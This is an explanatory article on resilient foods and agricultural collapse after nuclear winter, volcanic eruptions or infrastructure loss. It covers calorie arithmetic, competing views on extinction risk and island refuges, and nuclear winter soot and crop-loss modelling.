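# Resilient foods and the risk of human extinction after agricultural collapse

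## What agricultural collapse and resilient foods are

Resilient foods are foods that people could quickly scale up and produce in bulk if ordinary farming failed across most of the world. The usual examples are seaweed, cold-tolerant crops moved to the tropics, sugar made from wood, and edible microbes that live on natural gas. Researchers study them as a response to agricultural collapse, a sudden, years-long loss of most of the world's crop production. A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption, a worldwide failure of electricity and industry, or a plant-killing disease could cause such a loss. Modern agriculture has never collapsed this way, so most of the evidence comes from climate and crop models, engineering estimates and smaller disasters.

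*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a 2014 book by the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce. Much of the later work comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation that also urges governments to prepare. Denkenberger and García Martínez both belong to it. Older texts use the terms "alternate foods" or "alternative foods" for resilient foods.

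### What the food supply rests on

Wheat, maize, rice and soybeans provide about 60% of the calories people eat, and five countries (China, the United States, India, Russia and Brazil) grow most of the world's supply, according to Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*. These crops need sunlight, rain at the right time, and enough warm months in a row to ripen. A drop of a few degrees in average temperature can therefore ruin a harvest by ending the growing season too early, even in a place that stays well above freezing for most of the year.

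High yields also depend on industry. Farmers use tractors, fuel, irrigation pumps, pesticides and synthetic fertiliser, and factories make nitrogen fertiliser mostly from natural gas. A mild example of disruption to these supplies occurred in 2026. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO, 2026) expects world output of nitrogen fertiliser to fall in 2026, largely because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted energy supplies and trade. By December, fertiliser and fuel costs were weighing on farmers' planting decisions for 2027 in several major producing countries.

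Trade then carries some of the harvest to people who do not grow enough of their own food. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) puts cereal trade for the 2026/27 season at 507.7 million tonnes, about 17% of the cereals the world will use. Some countries rely on imports from a handful of exporters for much of their food.

The world uses almost all of each harvest within a year. FAO forecast in early December that the world would harvest 3,000 million tonnes of cereals in 2026, the second-largest crop on record, and use 2,974 million tonnes in the 2026/27 season, leaving a surplus of about three days of consumption. World stores amount to months of supply, and they rise and fall with the farming calendar. In the United States they are lowest in September, just before the maize and soybean harvest, and highest in December, so the amount of food in storage when a catastrophe struck would depend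 a good deal on the month.

García Martínez and colleagues report that 36% of the calories in the world's crops go to farm animals and another 9% to biofuel and other non-food uses. Animals turn little of their feed into food, since a chicken needs about eight calories of feed for each calorie of meat, and cattle need more than thirty. If people ate every crop directly, the calories available to them would rise by about 70%. Redirection means giving people the crops now used for feed and biofuel, and it is the largest source of spare calories in the present food system.

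### Three kinds of catastrophe

*It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) defines a global catastrophic food failure as a rapid loss of 5–10% or more of the world's food supply that lasts several years and overwhelms normal ways of coping. Agricultural collapse is at the extreme end of that range. The literature describes three versions of it.

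Sunlight reduction begins when an event throws vast amounts of fine particles into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather. Rain cannot wash them out there, so they stay for years and block part of the sunlight. The ground cools, less water evaporates, and rainfall drops. The particles could be sulfates from a large volcanic eruption, particles from an asteroid or comet impact, or soot from cities burning in a nuclear war. When the cause is soot from a nuclear war, the result is called nuclear winter. Researchers measure its severity by the amount of soot in the upper atmosphere, in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. Jehn and colleagues use 37 Tg to represent a war between India and Pakistan with 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. The usual worst case is 150 Tg, which represents a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

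In an infrastructure loss, electricity and industry fail around the world, while sunlight and rainfall stay the same. Researchers have proposed several causes, including nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics; extreme solar storms; coordinated cyberattacks; and a pandemic so deadly that workers in essential industries die or stay at home. These causes are not equally convincing. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* acknowledges that a solar storm like that of 1859 would be unlikely to cause a loss on this scale directly. Harvests would fall in two steps, because farmers would still have some stocks of fuel, pesticide and fertiliser in the first year. Once those ran out, yields of the main staples would drop by more than a third, and the food would have to reach cities without a working fuel supply.

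*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) uses a thought experiment to test how a country with working industry would cope without agriculture. Every crop dies at once, and nobody can grow plants outdoors again. Livestock farming ends too, and in the strictest version people cannot fish or use dead wood. Factories, power stations and people survive the event unharmed, but the country studied, the United States, cannot trade. Richards calls an instantaneous loss unrealistic.

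| | Sunlight reduction | Infrastructure loss | Total loss of agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | Light, warmth and rain | Electricity, fuel, fertiliser, transport | All outdoor crops and livestock |
| How it unfolds | Cooling within weeks, coldest two to three years after a nuclear war | Industry stops at once; yields fall further after about a year | Everything at once |
| When it ends | After roughly a decade, as the particles settle | When people rebuild grids and factories | Never |
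| What remains | Some farmland in warm regions; industry away from any war zone | Sun, rain, soil, seed, hand tools and draught animals | Industry and the whole population |

The timings for nuclear winter come from climate simulations. In an analysis of whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, Rodriguez assumes that survivors would have to do without traditional farming for a decade at most. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that most of the simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, and that slower changes, such as those in the oceans, could continue beyond that.

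Total loss of agriculture is the most extreme of the three for crops, but it leaves machines intact. A country that could feed itself after losing all its crops might still starve in an infrastructure loss, when fields would still produce crops but food factories could not run. A full-scale nuclear war could cause both sunlight reduction and infrastructure loss, and García Martínez and colleagues treat that combination as the worst realistic case.

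### What makes a food resilient

García Martínez and colleagues set three tests for a method of producing food. It must be able to reliably feed a significant portion of the world's population, keep production high through the crisis while resources are short, and scale up fast enough to deliver food before stores run out.

Many familiar ideas fail at least one of these requirements. Growing crops under electric lamps cannot be scaled up enough, since Richards finds that feeding the United States this way would take several times the electricity the country generates. Chickens and pigs are unsuitable in a crisis because they compete with people for grain, but García Martínez and colleagues keep cattle and sheep on their list because these can live on grass and crop residues. Speed is the strictest requirement, and how quickly production must start depends on how much food is stored. A factory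 that begins producing eighteen months after the catastrophe would help a country with two years of food but would be too late for one with six months.

Whether a food qualifies also depends on the catastrophe. Relocated crops suit a reduction in sunlight, because parts of the tropics would stay warm enough to grow them, but they are impossible by definition if all agriculture is lost. Microbes that feed on natural gas need no sun or soil, but they do need gas pipelines, steel tanks and steady power, so a loss of infrastructure would rule them out almost everywhere.

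None of the three tests concerns nutrition. Sugar from wood could pass them all, but a person who ate nothing else would die of malnutrition, so the literature evaluates combinations of foods as well as single ones. The definition also excludes redirection, rationing and cutting waste, which stretch the food that already exists or that farms still produce. García Martínez and colleagues class these measures separately, as conservation.

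### The calorie arithmetic

Nearly every estimate in the field rests on one multiplication:

food needed = 2,100 kcal × number of people × number of days

UNHCR's *Emergency food assistance standard* (2025), the UN refugee agency's guideline for humanitarian relief, gives a minimum of 2,100 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on a food label) per person per day. JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026) puts the world population at 8.3 billion, so providing everyone with that minimum would take about 17.4 trillion kcal a day, or 6.4 quadrillion a year.

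Benn (2004), answering a question in the British Parliament about emergency rations, equated 2,100 kcal with roughly 600 grams of grain. On that basis, the world needs about 5 million tonnes of grain a day, or 1,800 million tonnes a year. The 2026 cereal harvest would feed everyone for about 600 days if people ate all of it, and a store of 1,000 million tonnes would last 200 days.

García Martínez and colleagues state that the maize that went into American biofuel in 2022, about 5.2 billion bushels, would have met the calorie needs of 600 million people. A bushel of maize weighs about 25.4 kg, so the total is 132 million tonnes. At a ration of 219 kg per person per year, that would feed 603 million people for a year, close to their figure.

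According to ENN's *Summary of the revised joint WFP/UNHCR Guidelines*, relief agencies raised the ration from 1,900 to 2,100 kcal in 1998 to cover a typical population in a developing country with light physical activity and ordinary temperatures. This ration would be too little for survivors of a nuclear winter, who would be colder, or for the many survivors of an infrastructure loss who would be doing heavy farm work by hand. The UNHCR standard also includes protein, fat, vitamins and minerals, which a calorie count leaves out.

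Food waste also affects how long reserves last. Richards assumes that American consumers, who now waste about 33% of their food, would cut that to 13% in an emergency. For a person to eat 2,100 kcal, reserves would have to supply about 3,130 kcal at the current rate of waste and about 2,410 kcal at the lower rate, so the same reserves would last 30% longer at the lower rate. Two estimates of how long reserves would last can therefore differ by months because they assume different amounts of waste in kitchens and warehouses.

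### Famine, collapse, failure to recover and extinction

Famine is mass death from hunger. It can occur without a global food shortage, often because the people most in need cannot afford the food that exists or are denied it for political reasons. After an agricultural collapse, the world would be short of food, and unequal access would determine who went hungry.

Rodriguez defines the collapse of civilisation as an event in which approximately all of the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government) produce little or nothing at the same time for more than six months. *Civilizational collapse*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses the term more loosely and counts a drastic and lasting fall in the world's population as a collapse by itself. A famine that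 killed half of humanity while power stations and governments kept running would be a collapse under the entry's definition but not under Rodriguez's. The stricter definition is more useful here because it separates the number of deaths from whether society still functions.

Failure to recover means that a collapse becomes permanent. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future, distinguishes unrecoverable collapse from extinction. After an unrecoverable collapse, people would still be alive, perhaps millions of them, but they would never rebuild civilisation.

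Even a famine that killed most of humanity would kill far fewer people than extinction would. The world's population is four times what it was a century ago, according to IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026). A famine that killed 6.2 billion people would be by far the worst event in history, but it would leave about as many people alive as there were in the 1920s. If 90% of humanity died, 830 million would remain. Estimates of the minimum viable population, the smallest group that could persist and repopulate, run from about 100 to 5,000 people. A catastrophe would have to kill 99.99994% of people to leave only 5,000.

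The aims differ similarly in how much food they require. Feeding the whole world for a year takes about 1,800 million tonnes of grain. Feeding 5,000 people for a year takes about 1,100 tonnes, a small part of the cargo of one bulk carrier. Preventing collapse would take an amount somewhere between the two, but there is no comparable figure because it depends on whether enough engineers, farmers and officials in some region can eat and keep working. The 1,100 tonnes is also a minimum. Rodriguez's survivors would have to find clean water and shelter and live through cold, disease and fighting over what was left, and having enough food would help with only some of that.

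## The main views on resilient foods and human survival

Writers on agricultural collapse hold roughly five positions on resilient foods. Some think these foods could prevent famine and so protect humanity's future. Others think some people would survive anyway, that a few well-placed islands matter more, that nuclear winter might be much milder than people fear, or that politics would decide who eats. The positions overlap. For example, Alan Robock, a climate scientist who argues for abolishing nuclear weapons, co-wrote *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes* (2015) with Seth Baum and the field's two founders, Denkenberger and Pearce.

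### Famine is preventable, and preventing it protects the future

According to ALLFED's *Our History*, Denkenberger read Ron Spinosa's paper *Fungi and Sustainability* in 2011. Spinosa predicted that if the worst happened, fungi would rescue the planet and perhaps prepare it for some future intelligent species. Westword's *This Organization Is Working on a Post-Apocalypse Food Plan* quotes Denkenberger's reaction, "why don't we just eat the mushrooms and not go extinct?" Mushrooms need no sunlight and grow on dead wood, which would be plentiful after a catastrophe that darkened the sky, because many trees would die.

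Denkenberger took the idea to Pearce, and they looked for other similar foods. *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2014) covers volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, nuclear winter, sudden climate change, and new weeds, pests, bacteria and diseases that could wipe out crops. As an extreme test, they tried to work out how to feed every living person for five years after farming had completely collapsed.

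They argue that few governments or families could afford to store five years of food in advance. Denkenberger (2015), summarising the book in a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, adds that buying so much food would raise its price and kill some of the people who already struggle to pay for it. They conclude that the food would have to be produced after the catastrophe.

The next premise is that the world contains enormous amounts of energy in forms people cannot digest, mainly trees and fossil fuels. Certain bacteria live on natural gas, and people could eat them. Enzymes can break wood down into sugar. Fungi can grow on logs, or partly rot the wood so that beetles, rats, chickens or cattle can eat it. People could also extract food from leaves. Denkenberger and Pearce compared the calories each method could yield with what humanity needs, and estimated how quickly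 each could expand. They concluded that the methods together could feed everyone if people planned carefully and countries cooperated.

Pearce said in *Bacterial Slime*, a Michigan Tech news article, that this conclusion came from looking "purely at technical viability" and ignored the social problems that already leave millions of people hungry. *Feeding Everyone* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2015), a journal paper, states that its estimate holds only if the catastrophe does not destroy infrastructure on a massive scale and if cooperation and trade do not break down. *Alternative Foods as a Solution to Global Food Supply Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Pearce, 2016) describes these foods as a last resort, because scaling them up would use natural resources heavily and require difficult social coordination.

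The last part of the argument connects famine to humanity's long-term future. Denkenberger wrote in 2015 that mass starvation might cause civilisation to collapse and that, because recovery is not guaranteed, the loss could affect many future generations. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and colleagues included the "collapse and nonrecovery" of civilisation in the long-term harm they modelled. Collapse without recovery would count as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential.

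Denkenberger founded ALLFED in 2017 with Ray Taylor, a medic who had worked on disaster preparedness in Madagascar. By the time García Martínez and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, the plan had changed a good deal from the book's. The book covered what people could eat if the sun went dark and every plant died. The review is mostly about a dimmer, colder world in which some plants still grow, so it gives much more space to cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses, seaweed and grazing animals. It leaves out the book's proposal to raise chickens on rotted wood. It also covers the loss of infrastructure, which the 2015 estimate assumed would not happen, and ranks trade and redirection as the most important measures.

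The current argument is that food reserves would run out long before farming recovered, but redirection and resilient foods could fill the gap if governments had prepared and countries kept trading. People who can eat are less likely to fight over what remains, so some or all societies would keep functioning. The risk of permanent loss would then fall, because civilisation would not have to recover from a collapse. García Martínez and colleagues are more cautious about this last step than about the food itself. They write that resilient foods "could" reduce the risk of global collapse in the worst scenarios by helping a few places to remain complex, functioning societies.

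### Some people would survive anyway

Denkenberger's first thought was of saving humanity from extinction. Luke Oman, Luisa Rodriguez and Jeffrey Ladish each think extinction would be improbable after a catastrophe of this kind, even if nobody had prepared.

Rodriguez first argues that no plausible catastrophe would strike the whole world equally hard. A nuclear winter might end farming in most of the Northern Hemisphere but leave parts of the Southern Hemisphere usable. The survivors would be scattered in many groups, each facing its own droughts, diseases and fights, and humanity would go extinct only if every group died out.

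The mathematics is simple. If each group has a probability *p* of dying out, and the fate of one group has no bearing on the fate of another, then the probability that all *n* groups die out is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*

This number shrinks very quickly as *n* grows, even when *p* is close to 1. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. A threat that struck all the groups together would make extinction more likely than the formula implies.

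Rodriguez's second premise is that the much smaller population left after the deaths could live for some time on the food remaining in shops and warehouses, and would use that time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Rodriguez takes seriously the objection that most people now don't know how to do these things. Fit, well-supplied European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers did not know how to find food there. Rodriguez replies that many people alive today are subsistence farmers, who already have the skills.

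Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, considers how a nuclear war could kill everyone. There are too few warheads for the blasts to do so. Lethal fallout would be patchy and fade within weeks, and many countries far from the fighting would receive little of it. The remaining threat is nuclear winter. Ladish expects most people to starve in a severe one, but also expects some farming to continue near the equator and some small groups to seize and guard food stores. The stores would run out before the sky cleared, but they would give those groups time to find other food. Ladish puts the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would cause extinction below 1%.

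Ladish quotes a far lower estimate still from Oman, a climate scientist who wrote one of the main nuclear winter studies with Robock. Oman points out that early humans survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which may have cooled the world about as much as a severe nuclear winter would. Oman pictures survivors largely in the Southern Hemisphere, living mainly by fishing and on poor harvests grown without fuel or fertiliser.

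If these three are right, resilient foods can reduce the risk of extinction only slightly, because the risk is already small. Their main benefit would be feeding billions of people who would otherwise starve, and perhaps keeping civilisation going. This conflicts with the ALLFED position less than it may seem to. Rodriguez deliberately leaves aside whether survivors might stagnate for centuries or fall into a permanent dystopia, and the ALLFED argument depends on such outcomes. Ladish also counts ALLFED's foods among the reasons to expect survivors. Someone could consistently believe that extinction is very unlikely, that permanent collapse is a serious danger, and that resilient foods are worth paying for.

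### Secure a few places where complex society can continue

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson study how New Zealand and other islands would fare in a global catastrophe. In a post summarising this research, they call human extinction unlikely after a loss of sunlight, for much the same reasons as Rodriguez. But they think an existential catastrophe is still possible, because the survivors might lose modern industry and never get it back.

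The ocean holds heat, so islands cool less than the interiors of continents. Using other researchers' estimates of crop losses, Boyd and Wilson found five island nations that could still feed their own people in the worst case: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. If one or more of these kept its factories, hospitals, universities and government, it could later help the rest of the world rebuild. Researchers call such a place a "node of persisting complexity".

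Ord found it hard to see why New Zealand would not survive with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson disagree because New Zealand imports all of its refined fuel, moves its food almost entirely by road, and lacks the factories to make many spare parts. If ships stopped coming, fuel would run short, machines would break down, and each failure would cause others. They think the country could return to something like eighteenth-century farming, even while growing enough to eat.

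Boyd and Wilson's policy advice therefore differs from ALLFED's. They advise many countries to pursue resilient foods, but they think Australia and New Zealand might do better to protect transport, energy and manufacturing, for example with farm machinery that runs on biodiesel or electricity, stocks of critical components, and trade agreements with near neighbours. In a reply to a reader, Boyd adds that the world should have at least two prepared islands, in different hemispheres, in case a volcano or an attack disables one.

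A plan like this aims to ensure that somebody can rebuild, so it could succeed even if most of humanity starved. It also depends on the outside world more than the word "refuge" suggests. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review that Boyd co-authored, compares how countries would cope with sunlight reduction, infrastructure loss and pandemics. Australia came up most often as a resilient country, but the review concludes that no place on Earth is a complete refuge and that even Australia would need continued trade and cooperation.

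### Nuclear winter may be much milder than feared

Most research on resilient foods uses nuclear winter as its main example. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that a war between India and Pakistan would cause one. Their argument, in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), concerns how much smoke from the explosions would reach the upper atmosphere.

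Soot rises above the rain and stays there for years only if the fire beneath it is very intense. Reisner and colleagues simulated the fireball, the spread of fire through a city, and the resulting smoke. In their simulations, the vast majority of the soot stayed below about 12 km, the height at which weather systems end. When they fed that result into a climate model, the cooling was much weaker and shorter than earlier studies had found, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter.

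They also ran the climate model with soot placed high in the atmosphere from the start, as earlier researchers had done, and got similar cooling. The two sides therefore largely agree on what soot would do once it was high up, but disagree about how much would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise attributes the disagreement to how each group treats the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a nuclear explosion in a crowded city.

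The Los Alamos study covers only a regional war, not a full-scale war between the largest nuclear powers. Ladish, who finds Reisner's side of the dispute more convincing, expects the same reasoning to lower estimates of the cooling from a larger war too. Ladish also says that military planners know about nuclear winter and may avoid targeting cities for that reason, though their plans are secret.

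If Reisner and colleagues are right about the fires, and if the result carries over to larger wars, resilient foods are much less urgent. A shortfall of a few per cent lasting a few years would be a serious food crisis and would probably kill many poor people. But governments could cover most of it by redirecting crops and drawing on stores, without building new food factories. The argument doesn't apply to volcanic eruptions, crop diseases or infrastructure loss, so people preparing mainly for those would have little reason to change their plans.

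### Politics comes first

Robock and Florian Jehn both think that the decisive problems are political, but they have different problems in mind.

Robock focuses on the cause of the catastrophe. Smoke from burning cities would spread around the globe, so a nuclear war would starve people in countries that took no part in it. As long as the weapons exist, somebody may use them, deliberately or by accident. Robock therefore regards a ban on nuclear weapons as the only lasting solution. Ladish proposes a more modest step, in which the largest nuclear powers would commit not to target most cities. This would remove much of the fuel for a nuclear winter even if a war took place.

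A backup food supply could in theory work against this aim. Mikhail Gorbachev named fear of nuclear winter as one of the reasons for cutting the Soviet arsenal, and governments might fear nuclear war less if they believed their people would have food afterwards. Denkenberger and Pearce acknowledged this moral hazard when they published their book, but argued that the benefits of a backup plan would outweigh it, partly because disarmament would not reduce the threat from supervolcanoes, which nobody can prevent. Robock's work with them on food supply suggests that he sees no need to choose between disarmament and backup food.

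In a 2026 submission to a United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war, published on the blog Existential Crunch, Jehn agrees with ALLFED that nothing in physics or current technology would stop humanity from producing enough food in a nuclear winter. But the food would grow in some countries while the hungry lived in others, and a government that feared a shortage at home would be tempted to ban exports, which would give its neighbours reason to do the same. Jehn cites the rice crisis of 2007–2008 as a small example of how such bans spread, and thinks there is a high chance that they could shut down world trade after a nuclear war.

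Europe's response to the Tambora eruption of 1815 is also a hopeful example. The eruption ruined harvests, and Europe averted famine only by importing grain from Russia, according to Jehn, Rössler and colleagues. They also found that the quality of a country's government mattered for every type of catastrophe they examined, and that several of the studies they reviewed gave social conditions more weight than environmental ones.

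Jehn concludes that governments should settle before any war begins how countries would share the remaining food, what importing countries could do about a worldwide shortage, and who would make emergency decisions when every delay leaves more people hungry. Researchers have hardly begun to study these questions. Denkenberger and Pearce listed cooperation and trade as conditions of their estimate, and Jehn sees meeting those conditions as most of the problem.

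### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist. Most of them turn on questions of fact:

1. How much food would the world lose, and for how long? The Los Alamos group and Robock's group give very different answers for nuclear war, and the scale of every other problem depends on who is right.
2. How long would existing food reserves last? This sets the deadline for any new source of food, and it determines how much time Rodriguez's survivors would have to learn to feed themselves.
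3. How much could people still grow with less sunlight and warmth? ALLFED now relies heavily on relocated crops and seaweed, and the case for island refuges assumes that harvests there would hold up.
4. Could microbes, wood sugar and synthetic fat feed large numbers of people without farming, as the 2014 book proposed?
5. Could industry build the necessary factories before reserves ran out?
6. Would all of these sources together feed everyone, and would the food reach the people who needed it? ALLFED's claim that famine is preventable depends on the answer, and Jehn doubts that trade would survive without agreements made in advance.
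7. What could people produce if electricity and industry failed? The early estimates assumed that they would not fail on a massive scale, while Boyd and Wilson fear a slower version of the same failure in countries cut off from trade.
8. Could such a famine end in human extinction, or in a collapse from which the survivors never recovered? Oman, Rodriguez and Ladish think extinction very unlikely, but their arguments say much less about permanent collapse.
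9. How much of the risk would preparation remove, and at what cost? The answer would show whether money for resilient foods does more good than the same money spent on island refuges or on preventing nuclear war.

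## How much food would be lost, and for how long

A nuclear war would ruin harvests in distant countries only if warheads started huge fires in places with plenty to burn, the fires made a lot of soot that rose into the stratosphere and stayed there, and the ground below cooled enough, for long enough, to stop crops from ripening. An error about any early step affects the estimate of how many people would go hungry. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on the subject since the 1980s, points out in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture at Stanford University, that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to the whole population of the Earth.

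The US Congress asked for an independent review of the whole chain of effects, published as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no simulations of its own. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about how cities would burn and how people would behave.

### From warheads to soot

The first unknown is how many warheads a war would use. Some older studies assumed that countries would fire every weapon they had. The committee thought they would more likely fire about half, and it proposed that future studies simulate four wars, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. About 12,500 warheads exist, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of ways humanity might die out. The usual worst case, 150 Tg of soot, assumes that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities in seven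 countries. That is more than twice the number in the committee's largest war. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 Tg.

To estimate the soot from a given set of fires, the National Academies committee borrows a formula from research on burning vegetation:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

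Estimates of how much fuel cities contain vary widely. Hamburg, where bombing caused a firestorm in 1943, held about 156 kg of burnable material per square metre, and Hiroshima about 39 kg. One survey put American cities at 14 to 21 kg on average, while other estimates for city centres run from 100 kg to more than 600 kg. Toon's group works from population instead and assumes 11 tonnes of fuel per person. When researchers checked that method in Washington, D.C., they found 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use.

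The share of fuel that burns depends on the type of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge into one, which draws in air from all sides and burns nearly all the fuel. In a conflagration, wind drives a moving front of flame, and Toon's group assumes that half the fuel burns. Collapsed concrete could also bury fuel and keep it from burning.

Toon's group uses 20 grams for the last term, soot per kilogram of fuel burned. Measurements give about 7.7 grams for burning buildings, about half a gram for forest fires, and 39 to 53 grams for burning crude oil, so a war that hit refineries and oil stores would produce unusually large amounts of soot for the fuel burned.

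These differences multiply together. The table applies the formula to 100 fires, each covering the area of the Hiroshima firestorm (11.65 square kilometres), assuming all the fuel burns.

| Fuel per square metre | Soot at 7.7 g per kg of fuel | Soot at 20 g per kg of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (roughly what the Los Alamos group assumed) | 0.09 Tg | 0.23 Tg |
| 39 kg (Hiroshima) | 0.35 Tg | 0.91 Tg |
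| 156 kg (Hamburg) | 1.4 Tg | 3.6 Tg |

The highest figure is 40 times the lowest, although the fires burn the same area. The smallest war in the standard studies uses 100 warheads of about Hiroshima's size and produces 5 Tg of soot. By this arithmetic, producing that much soot would take at least as much fuel per square metre as Hamburg had.

### How the soot reaches the stratosphere

Rain and snow remove most soot from the lower atmosphere within about a week, so the height of the smoke matters as much as the amount. The National Academies committee puts the bottom of the stratosphere at about 7 km over the poles and up to 20 km over the Equator. The smoke from Hamburg rose an estimated 9 to 12 km. A column like that could reach the stratosphere in the far north, but it would stop well short of it in the tropics.

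Soot can also rise by absorbing sunlight and warming the air around it. Satellites tracked smoke from the 2019–2020 Australian wildfires as it climbed from 14 km to 30 km between January and March 2020. The committee used the same fires to estimate that 28% of a fire's smoke gets through, give or take 27 percentage points.

Wildfire smoke is an imperfect guide to the smoke from a burning city. Only about 2.5% of the Australian smoke was soot, and the rest was organic matter, which absorbs less sunlight. Burning buildings give off much sootier smoke, but some nuclear war simulations go to the other extreme and treat it as pure soot, which rises faster and higher and stays in the air longer than a mixture would. Water vapour condensing in the smoke column releases heat that can lift the smoke by several kilometres, but the cloud it forms can also rain the soot out. The committee calls this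 removal by rain a major unknown.

A firestorm makes the strongest smoke column, but it needs at least about 40 kg of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, light winds, and a burning area larger than 1.3 square kilometres. Most climate studies assume that every warhead would start a firestorm, which the committee thinks unlikely. By published averages, much of urban America has too little fuel for one. Toon's group replies that conflagrations might burn as much fuel as firestorms and send smoke as high. The committee accepts that some wildfires have put smoke straight into the stratosphere without a firestorm.

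### Cooling, darkness and ultraviolet light

Most current food estimates use climate simulations that Toon, Robock and their colleagues published in 2019. In these, 5 Tg of soot cools the world's farming regions by up to 1.5 °C, and 150 Tg cools them by up to 14.8 °C. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5 °C colder than now in the last Ice Age. Average sunlight on the farming regions drops by 10 watts per square metre in the mildest case and by 130 in the worst. Rainfall also decreases, especially where farmers rely on summer monsoons. Temperatures stay below normal for more than ten years.

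The physics here is better established than the physics of burning cities, and other climate models have given nearly the same results for the 5 Tg and 150 Tg cases. But the researchers ran each of the larger cases only once, always with the soot entering the air in mid-May. The National Academies committee found that scientists were relying on a single model for the oceans, and warned that sea ice and snow, which reflect sunlight, might prolong the cold well after the soot had gone.

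Soot would also damage the ozone layer by heating the stratosphere and speeding up the reactions that destroy ozone. At first the smoke would block ultraviolet light along with the rest of the sunlight, but as it thinned, more ultraviolet would reach the ground than before the war. Le Page (2026) reports in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* that Zhihong Zhuo, a climate scientist in Montreal, has found that such a war could harm the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. For people, the main danger is to their food. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) concludes that skin cancer from the extra ultraviolet would kill a tiny number of people compared with famine.

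### Six wars and their harvests

The most widely quoted estimate of the food loss comes from Lili Xia of Rutgers University, Robock and colleagues, published in 2022. They took six wars from the climate simulations, with between 5 and 150 Tg of soot, and fed the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight into two models. One simulated the growth of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat worldwide, and the other simulated fish stocks and fishing. They assumed that other crops would do as badly as those four and that livestock output would fall in line with the supply of grass and feed.

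Crop calories fell by 7% on average over the first five years in the 5 Tg case and by up to 50% in the 47 Tg case. At 150 Tg they fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish catches fell less because the sea cools more slowly than the land, but wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories, too little to make up for the lost crops.

Losses were worst far from the Equator in the Northern Hemisphere. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a meeting report from a group of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, describes similar results for the Nordic countries, where staple crops fail almost completely for up to five years in some models. Xia's team found that Australia did far better than most countries, partly because colder weather there suits spring wheat.

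The team then worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. The table shows the case in which people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, with the change in calories relative to 2010.

| Soot (Tg) | Warheads and size | Killed directly | Change in the world's food calories, year 2 | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 × 15 kt | 27 million | +13.5% | 255 million |
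| 16 | 250 × 15 kt | 52 million | −5.7% | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 × 50 kt | 97 million | −17.4% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 × 100 kt | 127 million | −28.1% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 × 100 kt | 164 million | −36.7% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 × 100 kt | 360 million | −77.1% | 5.3 billion |

The first five wars are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between the United States, its allies and Russia. The headlines of "more than 2 billion" and "more than 5 billion" deaths are based on these figures.

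### What the famine figures assume

In the 16 Tg row, the world loses less than 6% of its food, but 926 million people have none. This is because Xia's team assumed that all international food trade would stop, and that each government would share out food to keep as many people as possible alive on 1,911 kcal a day, while everyone else would get nothing and die.

In the mildest war, the whole toll comes from the halt in trade. With half the feed grain going to people, the world would have more food than in 2010, even after the soot. The study also shows that if trade had stopped in 2010 without a war, about 5% of people, or some 350 million, would have lacked food from their own country, which is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg row.

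If the world shared its food equally, wasted none at home and ate all the grain now fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. At 150 Tg, with half the feed grain redirected and no household waste, the average would be about 820 kcal per person per day, enough to support only a little over two in five people on the study's ration. Sharing could therefore prevent nearly all of the famine in a regional war, but in the worst case the world would have to find new sources of food.

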